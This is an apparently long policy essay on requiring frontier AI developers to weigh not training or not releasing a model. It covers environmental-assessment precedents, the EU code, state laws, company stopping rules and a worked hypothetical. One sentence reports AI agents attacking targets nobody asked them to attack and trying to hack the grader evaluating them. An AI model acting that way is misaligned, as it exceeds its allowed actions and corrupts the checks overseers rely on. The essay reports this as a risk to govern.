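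Outsiders have few ways to press organizations to take the question seriously. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that environmental assessment works partly because the public can go to court over how regulators handle it. With AI, developers hold most of the information, and US courts often do not recognize harm from an algorithm as grounds for a lawsuit. Companies may prefer not to study possible harms, because they can be liable for failing to act on dangers they know about.

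Metcalf and colleagues want AI assessment laws to give the public the right to see and contest the documents. Without those rights, a police department or company could write one sentence about not proceeding, and nobody could make it write a better one. The environmental model is a less reliable guide here than it was in 2022. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on NEPA reviews, and the Act of December 2026 keeps a project's approval in effect while the agency corrects a faulty review.

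### Why a single task is easier to assess

Most of these instruments are designed for an organization that wants to use AI for a particular job. Suppose a city is considering software to process applications for public housing. Caseworkers currently take ten weeks and wrongly reject 8 in every 100 eligible applicants. In a trial, the software takes two weeks and wrongly rejects 6. In another, the city shortens the application form and hires two more caseworkers, and its caseworkers then take four weeks and wrongly reject 5. These figures are invented, but a real city could collect similar ones within a few months.

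The city might reasonably choose the software if speed matters most, or the extra caseworkers if fairness does. It has a defined task, an existing process to compare with and records of how well that process works. It also controls the outcome, because no other city will process those applications with AI if this one decides against it. If the software turns out badly, the city can go back to using caseworkers.

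A developer deciding whether to build a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. The same model might process housing applications, write software, tutor children and help someone forge documents. No existing process does all of that, so there is no single non-AI alternative. To describe the world without the model, an assessor would have to consider how people would otherwise do each of those things, often with an older model or a rival's. People will also use the model in ways that nobody thought of before release.

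Defining a system's purpose too narrowly can also rule out the option of not building it, as it can with roads. Caseworkers can process housing applications fairly and quickly without an AI system, but if the stated purpose is to provide a highly capable general-purpose model, only a model can meet it.

Assessing every use separately would not settle whether to build the model either. Mehta and colleagues note that environmental statements had a similar weakness, because officials studied effects piecemeal and struggled to see the whole. Suppose 1,000 public agencies each consider using a new model for one task, and 900 have good reasons to go ahead. That is strong evidence that the model is useful, but none of the agencies would have studied the risk that a stranger uses it to help make a biological weapon, which has nothing to do with their tasks. The 100 agencies that decide against using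 the model do not reduce that risk, since the model is available either way.

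## What do frontier AI laws and company policies say about not training or not releasing?

Lawmakers and developers have also written rules for general-purpose models, as well as for specific uses of them. Many of these rules set out what a developer should do when a model is too dangerous, which sometimes includes holding it back. But requiring a developer to stop when the risk is too high is different from requiring it to compare going ahead with holding back.

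Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a developer refuses to release any model that it expects to cause more than 100 deaths. It assesses three models and also estimates how many deaths each would prevent:

| Model | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Under the limit | Compared with not releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 2,000 | Release | Release |
| Second | 90 | 10 | Release | Hold back |
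| Third | 110 | 5,000 | Hold back | Release |

The limit lets the developer release the second model, although it would cause more deaths than it prevented, and blocks the third. A limit is still easier to apply, because a developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons but can hardly test how many lives it will save. A law can also combine a limit with a comparison, as Article 6 of the Habitats Directive does by requiring a comparison of alternatives only for projects that exceed its limit on harm.

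### The EU code

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to study four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

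Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

A signatory first decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people get around the safeguards. It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards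 and reassess the risks.

This is a substantive duty, because the company may not release a model after certain results. But the company sets the limit itself. In the marsh road example, this would let the highway department decide how many hectares it could acceptably destroy, as long as it explained the number.

The rule covers development as well as release, so it could in principle stop a company from training a model, but the code focuses less on that decision. A signatory need not complete a full assessment until just before it puts a model on the market. During training, it may rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which should give it some warning before a dangerous training run.

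One measure in the code, titled "Reasons for proceeding", requires the company to justify why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. These requirements all concern whether going ahead is tolerable, so a company could meet them without naming any benefit of the model.

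The code discusses a model's benefits mainly in an introductory recital. It encourages companies to reduce dangers without losing useful abilities, for example by limiting the model's help with biological weapons but not with medicine. That could affect which safeguards a company chooses, but not whether it releases the model.

The code does let a company skip certain duties, such as outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, called the reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not know of anything else that would materially raise the risk. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so that model will usually be one of its own.

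This makes sense for a cheaper version of last year's model. But the comparison starts from the older model as a given, much as US regulators treated existing dams as a given when they renewed their licenses. A company can even compare against a model that never went through the code's full assessment, if it released that model before July 2025 and has no other grounds to think the risks are unacceptable.

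The code also exempts a model from its rules on preventing theft if people can already download a more capable one. A thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption applies the redundancy argument in a form that outsiders can check fairly easily.

The company must send its report to the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version. The company publishes only a summary, and only if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. Under the old US rules, the public could comment on a draft before the agency decided. Outsiders will seldom be able to use a report under the code to argue against releasing a model, because the company may already have released it.

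### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use one extensively in-house.

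The section does not identify any result that would require a developer to hold a model back, but it does require the developer to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to stop in certain circumstances, California can enforce that promise. The company can also remove the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes voluntary promises more reliable while they are in force, but it may also encourage companies to promise less.

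When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, summarizes the risk assessment and its results, and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. The list of intended uses is the nearest equivalent to a statement of purpose and need. The developer does not have to explain what good those uses would do or whether an older model could serve them just as well.

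New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The state's attorney general could have sought a court order against the developer and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, listed the deployment ban first among the main differences between the New York and California bills.

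Because of the word "unreasonable," courts might have compared releasing a model with holding it back. In American negligence law, judges often decide whether a risk was reasonable by weighing the danger against the activity's usefulness and the burden of avoiding the harm. A developer defending a release might have had to show that the model was useful. The state might have replied that waiting six months for better safeguards would have been a very small burden.

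New York's governor negotiated an amendment that removed the ban from the RAISE Act, so no court will rule on it. She signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

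The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

The amended Act still bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The items listed for the statement are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. None concerns what the model can do, so the requirement resembles a license only in form.

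The Act does compare the model with a world without it at one point, in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition leaves out dangers from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore ignore the danger if its model repeats a passage from a public chemistry textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's model. Several developers' own policies take the opposite approach and let them relax safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model.

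Illinois also has a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements of all three states' laws. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If the federal government adopts equivalent standards, developers could use them to meet some of their duties under the state laws.

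### When companies say they will stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of danger for each of three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

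Google DeepMind has a comparable rule in the September 2025 version of its framework. When a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only if its reviewers accept the argument. That version also extends the process to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

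Anthropic has changed its rule more than the others. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it replaced that unconditional promise with a promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

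None of these conditions for stopping depends on whether a model would do more good than harm. A nearly useless model with strong safeguards would pass, as the second model in the table did. Meta is a partial exception, because it committed in its February 2025 framework to consider benefits alongside risks when deciding how to develop and release a model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not explain there what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

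In the same essay, he proposed that Congress make some stopping rules compulsory. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the law he wants would bar a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. It would go further than the state laws by covering training and requiring a stopping rule. But it would still be a limit, so a developer with good enough safeguards would not have to show that anyone needed the model.

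### One published assessment in detail

OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss shows how a developer may use the no-action alternative as a baseline without analyzing it as an option. OpenAI was about to let anyone download the weights of two models when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests. He noted that the company could not take the weights back once it had published them.

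The main assessment covered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI first tested the model as it stood and found that it did not reach the High danger level.

That result alone was not very reassuring, because people who download a model can retrain it. OpenAI's staff therefore did what an attacker might do, training one version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and another to break into computer systems. They had the company's own training tools and expertise, which few attackers could match. Neither version reached the High level, and both generally did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own servers and had also rated below High.

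OpenAI then considered whether the release would make downloadable models significantly more capable in biology. It compared gpt-oss-120b with models already available for download from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to the specially trained version of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what attackers could do but would not significantly extend the most that downloadable models can do in biology.

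This last comparison uses the no-action alternative as its baseline, which here is what an attacker could download if OpenAI published nothing. The evidence was better than a general claim that others would release something similar, because the rival models already existed and OpenAI had tested them.

But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 5% more dangerous than the best one available. Each can truthfully report a small increase, but the last model is about 63% more dangerous than the best one available at the start. Environmental assessors call this a cumulative effect, and a study of a single project can easily miss it.

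OpenAI gave much less attention to the option of not publishing the weights. A bad enough test result would presumably have stopped the release. But in the model card, OpenAI did not compare publishing the weights with offering gpt-oss only through its own servers, where it could have watched for misuse and switched the model off. It also did not estimate what users would have lost without the weights. OpenAI made the case for open models in its announcement, where it stressed lower costs and wider access. The model card explained why OpenAI thought publishing the weights was safe enough, but readers had to weigh the benefits against the risks themselves.

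### Decisions to wait or withhold

Developers have held models back for reasons that their stopping rules did not cover. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organizations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold general release.

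The decision depended on comparing alternatives, even if Anthropic did not present it that way. General release would have helped both attackers and defenders. With no release, the flaws would have remained until someone else found them. Restricted release gave defenders a head start. Anthropic also considered substitution, because it expected other developers to have models with similar abilities before long. It explained this reasoning publicly but apparently did not publish an estimate of how many attacks each option would cause or prevent.

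On 30 November 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers can still use the models Anthropic already sells.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend, and the security work was mainly about protecting the weights. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

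Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's delay illustrates why postponement, which US regulations stopped listing as an alternative in 1978, can be useful. Anthropic loses little by waiting if its safeguards turn out to be adequate, and it can still choose not to train if they don't. But Amodei did not define the higher standard in the passage announcing the delay, so outsiders will have trouble judging in January whether Anthropic has met it.

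He also did not compare the delay with the alternatives. He described the downside of waiting, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He did not estimate the benefit, such as how much harder the weights would become to steal, or explain why six weeks was better than three or twelve.

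It is also uncertain what Anthropic would have done without the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the delay would change little. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a misleading announcement. Anthropic could answer the question better by publishing its earlier schedule and how it is using its chips during the delay.

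Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence that delaying a release costs a company little, because the announcement might have reassured investors about other things.

Amodei has said less about not training new models at all. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", for similar reasons. An honest no-action analysis would have to include these drawbacks, but they apply to stopping AI development as a whole. A company that skipped one model would still have its existing ones, so both the loss to medicine or science and the reduction in risk would be much smaller.

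Amodei did compare Anthropic with no action in the November essay. He argued that a company that built AI carefully could lead others to copy its safety practices, and so reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He acknowledged that staying ahead also accelerates the field. In the commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, objects that Amodei mostly asserts that careful development will turn out well. He also argues that Anthropic's example makes others race faster as well as more safely, and that the added safety isn't worth the added speed if Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

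Neither of them gave figures for this comparison, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's post offered illustrative ones. If Anthropic has an 80% chance of a good outcome when it moves quickly, and anyone else in the race has 60%, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. That conclusion depends entirely on the 20-point gap. If there were no gap, stopping would not reduce safety, and if Anthropic's presence also made rivals hurry, stopping would be safer.

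The pause on general release raises a different problem, because the company may still use the model internally. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. After that, its researchers can use the model to build a more capable successor while customers are still waiting for the first one.

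## What would a frontier AI assessment with a no-action alternative contain?

No law requires a developer to compare building a frontier model with not building it, so nobody has settled what the comparison should look like. The example below therefore uses an invented company and invented figures. It takes its steps from environmental assessment and its institutions from published proposals for AI, where those exist.

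Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model and plans a more capable one. The main training run would take four months and cost $3 billion. Two rivals are a few months behind. The company hopes that scientists will use the new model to find drugs, but it worries that someone might steal the model or use it to make a biological weapon.

### One assessment before training, another before release

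The company writes its first assessment before the main training run, when it can still decide not to train, to wait, or to build something smaller. It can also change what the model learns, for instance by leaving detailed papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data. But it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. People often learn about a model's abilities only after training, or even after release, as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The company would therefore have to estimate the model's abilities as ranges, based on small test models and on how much its last model improved on the one before.

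The company writes the second assessment before release, when it can test the finished model. Not training is no longer an option, but the company can still add safeguards, restrict access, keep the model in-house or delete it. By then it has spent the $3 billion, which makes release look better than it did at the start, as happened with the breeder reactor. The second assessment should therefore keep the purpose stated in the first and list the forecasts that turned out wrong. If the model is twice as good at biology as predicted, readers should trust the company's other predictions less.

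In 2024, Belfield proposed checks at the same two points. Before a large training run, a developer would give the government a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Eventually regulators might have to approve the run in advance, as they do for rocket launches. They might also use independent tests to decide whether to allow release. Belfield's checks are about whether the risk is acceptable, but the first could easily include a comparison with not training.

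Staff may use a model for months before customers do, so a check just before release can come too late. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 proposal that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. The imaginary company should likewise finish most of its second assessment before its staff start relying on the model.

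The first assessment can also come too early, as Judge Wright recognized in the breeder case. A good time to assess a frontier model is probably after the company has results from small test models but before it promises the new model to investors or customers. Buying chips commits the company less than pouring concrete commits a dam builder, because the company can drop the model and still use the chips to serve customers or train another one.

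### What is the model for?

If the company stated its purpose as "to release a more capable general model", the only alternatives left would be different ways of releasing that model. Not training it, keeping it in-house, improving the current model's tools and building a specialized model would all fail to meet the purpose. The purpose is therefore very narrow as a test of alternatives, even though people can use a general model for almost anything. As Kanatas and Smith note, the court in *Simmons*, the reservoir case, warned agencies against contriving "a purpose so slender" that it excludes competing alternatives.

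Suppose the company instead writes "to speed up drug discovery". Other options could now serve the purpose. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the regulatory process at seven to eight years. Take 7.5 years, and assume that the laboratory work beforehand currently takes four:

| Option | Laboratory work | Total time to approval |
|---|---|---|
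| No change | 4 years | 11.5 years |
| Current model with better laboratory software | 3 years | 10.5 years |
| Specialized drug-discovery model | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| New general model | 2 years | 9.5 years |

The new model saves two years compared with no change, but only six months compared with the specialized model. Faster trials might save more time than either model. Amodei suggests that regulators prepare now to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of some slow experiments, which would help regardless of which model found the drug.

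The company could fairly object that its general model would also write software and tutor children, so judging it on drugs alone understates its value. To account for this, the company could list its four or five most important intended benefits and estimate how much of each an existing or specialized model could provide. The benefit of building the general model is whatever those other models could not provide. The specialized model needs a risk assessment too, because a model that is very good at designing drugs might also be very good at designing poisons.

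In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the question was both "whether" to build AI and "how". If an assessment defines the purpose so that only a new general model can meet it, the assessment can consider only how to build the model, not whether to build it.

### Five options

Suppose the company settles on a purpose that covers drug discovery and several other benefits, and studies these options:

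- **Do not train.** The company keeps selling its current model.
- **Wait for a named safeguard.** It delays training for six months while it improves its security, then releases the model with restrictions.
- **Train for internal use only.** Its staff use the model, partly for the company's own drug research.
- **Release with restrictions.** Vetted customers use the model on the company's servers, with filters that block dangerous biology.
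- **Release generally.** Anyone can sign up to use the model on the company's servers.

For the second option, the company has to name the safeguard it is waiting for and say how anyone will know it is ready. Belfield describes a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, whose top levels are meant to protect a model's weights from theft by governments. The company could commit to waiting until outside experts confirm that its security has reached level 4.

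In the table below, benefits are lives saved over five years. Severe risk is the chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe in the same period.

| Option | Lives saved | Severe risk from the model | Rivals' likely response, and the risk it adds | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train | 3,000 | 0 | One probably fills the gap: 6 | Full, because the company can train later |
| Wait for a named safeguard | 4,500 | 2 | They win some customers and may hurry: 2 | Full until training starts |
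| Train for internal use only | 3,500 | 4 | One probably fills the gap: 6 | The company can delete its model but not a stolen copy |
| Release with restrictions | 5,000 | 5 | They copy some methods: 1 | The company can cut off access, but rivals keep what they learned |
| Release generally | 6,000 | 12 | They copy more and hurry: 2 | The company can cut off access, but cannot undo what users have done |

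Not training still saves an expected 3,000 lives because a rival's model would provide some of the same benefits. The company puts the chance of a replacement at 75%, and it expects the replacement to save 4,000 lives and carry a risk of 8 in 10,000. Multiplying both figures by 75%, as in the substitution formula, gives 3,000 lives and a risk of 6 in 10,000. Developers who expect to be replaced often talk only about the risk, but if a rival will build much the same model, a fair no-action analysis also has to count the benefits, since most of them will still arrive.

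There is some evidence that rivals would keep going. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That supports a high chance of replacement, but it isn't enough to determine whether the right figure is 75% or 50%.

Keeping the model in-house does badly in this table, even though it looks cautious, because the model can still be stolen or misbehave and customers go to a riskier competitor. In-house misbehavior is a realistic worry. In his September essay, Amodei described the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating their work.

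The risk of internal use also depends on whether staff use the model to study proteins, for example, or to build a more powerful successor. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this idea with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend heavily on the forecasting model, but they are a good reason for the company to treat drug research and AI research as separate internal options.

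### Which option looks best?

One way to compare the options is to subtract expected deaths from lives saved. General release has a total catastrophe risk of 14 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 1,400 expected deaths against 6,000 lives saved, a net gain of 4,600 lives. If it would kill ten million, expected deaths rise to 14,000, and general release has a net loss of 8,000 lives.

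| Option | Net lives saved if a catastrophe kills 1 million | Net lives saved if it kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train | 2,400 | −3,000 |
| Wait for a named safeguard | 4,100 | 500 |
| Train for internal use only | 2,500 | −6,500 |
| Release with restrictions | 4,400 | −1,000 |
| Release generally | 4,600 | −8,000 |

General release is best in the milder case and worst in the more severe one. Nobody can say with confidence how many people a catastrophe would kill, so a single column would be misleading. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. It also describes robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures instead of looking for the one that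 does best in a single future.

Waiting does well by that standard. It saves 500 fewer lives than general release in the milder case but 8,500 more in the severe one. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes would prefer waiting even if the severe case were quite unlikely. But the paper cautions that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI.

The estimate of rivals' behavior matters just as much, and it is probably the number a reviewer should check first. If the chance of a replacement were 25% instead of 75%, not training would save only 1,000 lives, but its risk would fall from 6 to 2, probably making it the least risky option.

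### Two rules applied to the same table

Suppose the company wants to release the model generally. Under a duty like NEPA's, it would have to study all five options seriously and record the results, but it could then go ahead with the release. The record would show that general release carries more than three times the total risk of waiting, which could be awkward with customers, investors and the company's own staff.

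An overriding public interest test would first need a threshold, as the EU's does, so that harmless models are exempt from the full process. One possible threshold comes from a draft bill by Anthropic. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To serve in this test, the threshold would also have to specify a probability, because nearly any capable model could contribute to 50 deaths in some imaginable chain of events.

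The imaginary model exceeds the threshold, so the company has to show that no less harmful option meets its aim. If the aim is to release a more capable general model, general release fails this test, because a restricted release meets the aim with less risk. A restricted release now also fails, because the company could wait six months and do the same thing more safely. The company might change its aim to "release a more capable general model this year", which would rule out waiting, but it would then have to explain why the public urgently needs the model this year.

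Even the option of waiting must pass the second condition, that the need is imperative. The company's revenue would not count, but the company could point out that waiting saves 1,500 more lives than not training and, on its own estimates, carries less total risk. An authority might accept that argument, or decide that gains that someone else could provide later are not imperative. The company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the chance of replacement, since a high figure makes not training look dangerous.

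If the aim is to speed up drug discovery, the company could prove the need more easily but would have more trouble ruling out alternatives. The authority would have to decide whether a specialized model that delivers drugs six months later still meets the aim. If it does and is safer, the company could not train the general model for that purpose.

| Stated aim | Duty like NEPA's | Overriding public interest test |
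|---|---|---|
| Release a more capable general model | The company may choose any option | Immediate release fails; waiting passes only if the need is imperative |
| Speed up drug discovery | The company may choose any option, including a specialized model | The general model fails if a safer model meets the aim |

The test would not block every powerful model. Suppose attackers were already exploiting flaws in hospital software, and only the new model could find those flaws quickly. The need would be urgent, and waiting would not meet it. A release restricted to the people who maintain the software might then satisfy both conditions, but a general release would not.

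### Why compensation does not carry over

The third EU condition, compensation, can work for a marsh because a new one can be created elsewhere and birds can move to it.

No one could make up for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, or left humanity unable to control its AI systems, by restoring something equivalent or creating a replacement in advance. Financial compensation would also be inadequate. At $1 million per death, it would total $1 trillion for a million deaths, which few companies could pay, and the people who died would receive nothing.

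Liability is the closest existing substitute. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but it gives little further reason for care once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. Payment also comes after the harm, whereas the EU rule is meant to put the replacement in place first.

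Before release, the company could pay for vaccine stockpiles or help hospitals repair their software. Both measures would be valuable, but they reduce the harm itself, so they are mitigation under the EU's distinction.

Compensation makes more sense for harms that people can recover from. Amodei proposes wage insurance, which would make up part of the loss when someone has to take a lower-paying job, and suggests taxing relevant companies to fund longer-term income support. A law could require similar measures for lost jobs. For irreversible global harm, lawmakers copying Article 6(4) would have to decide whether to keep its third condition, compensation. Dropping it would make the test weaker than the one for protected habitats, while keeping it could prohibit any model with even a small risk of catastrophe.

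### Who writes it and who checks it

The developer would probably write the first draft of the assessment because it knows most about the model, but it also has the most to gain from going ahead. Belfield suggests that independent assessors comment on a developer's case for a training run, or that outside auditors carry out the assessment themselves. Kim and colleagues note that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest but may lack access to critical data. One compromise would be for the developer to write about the model and its safeguards while an outside team writes the sections on rivals and on not training, because the developer's staff have little reason to make a strong case for canceling their own project.

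Amodei proposes giving the job of review to either a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The reviewers would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They would be well placed to check the risk column, but checking the benefits and the rivals' response would take other skills, such as health economics and knowledge of the chip market. Private reviewers might also be lenient with developers who could choose and pay them.

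Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, partly on the model of bank supervisors. These evaluators could be especially useful for a no-action analysis because they might see whether the company was seriously considering no action. If internal plans already included a launch date and a sales target, the evaluators could report that the comparison was a formality.

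Someone must also have the power to act on the review. In November Amodei proposed letting the government block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because no one can measure these risks well. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

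### What to publish, and what to do about a poor record

The company can't publish everything. Details of its security would help thieves, and some test results would help people who want to make weapons. Its training methods are trade secrets and could also help less careful rivals. But Katyal identifies this kind of secrecy as a central obstacle to holding companies accountable for their algorithms, and a company could easily use it to hide weak reasoning.

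The company could reasonably publish the purpose, the five options, the estimates as ranges and the reasons for its choice, and give the reviewers everything else. The reviewers, not the company, should decide what stays secret. If the company announces its training plans early, rivals may speed up their own work, but if it waits until training has begun, public comments can't affect whether it trains. It could publish the purpose and options early and leave out the dates and the size of the run.

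If training could continue while the company repaired a faulty study, as US projects now can, the first assessment would be nearly worthless, because four months of corrections could last as long as the training run itself. The company should have to wait until the reviewers accept the record as complete. The reviewers could apply something like the "hard look" standard that US courts use to judge whether an agency examined the effects properly, not whether it made the right choice. A deadline would prevent the reviewers from stopping a project by never answering.

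If a company trained a model without an acceptable record, regulators could fine the company or halt the training run. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance, a penalty that would matter even to a rich company. A poor record might also serve in court as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care, but the company's lawyers might then make the record as vague as possible.

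Reviewers could discourage vagueness by checking old forecasts. If the company predicted that a rival would release a similar model within three months, and no such model appeared for a year, reviewers could demand better evidence the next time it made that claim. This check works only when the company holds back or delays its model, because once it goes ahead, nobody can observe what its rivals would have done otherwise.

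## Should developers have to weigh not training or not releasing?

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed requiring frontier developers to compare their plans with not training or not releasing a model. Scholars have adapted environmental assessment to AI in general, and others have proposed rules that would stop a dangerous training run or release. The arguments for and against this requirement therefore come from people making related points, some of whom might reject it.

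The duty to weigh not training or not releasing has a weaker, procedural version, which requires only a written comparison, and a stronger, substantive version, which requires the developer to justify going ahead.

### What a written comparison could add

Most safety proposals for frontier models concern models that are too dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that developers not deploy a model if they can't confidently reduce its severe risks, and that they consider deleting it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) starts earlier, with developers testing weaker models to forecast what the next training run will produce, and delaying or pausing the run if the forecast is worrying enough. Under both proposals, a developer whose tests find nothing alarming can go ahead without asking whether the model is worth building.

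*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of general-purpose models, includes a short section called "When not to build", which points out that people choose which technologies to build, so their development is not inevitable. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) still found relatively little research on what encourages or discourages AI development in the first place. Mantelero recommends that assessors consider non-AI alternatives twice, the second time at the end of the assessment, when they know what harm the system might do.

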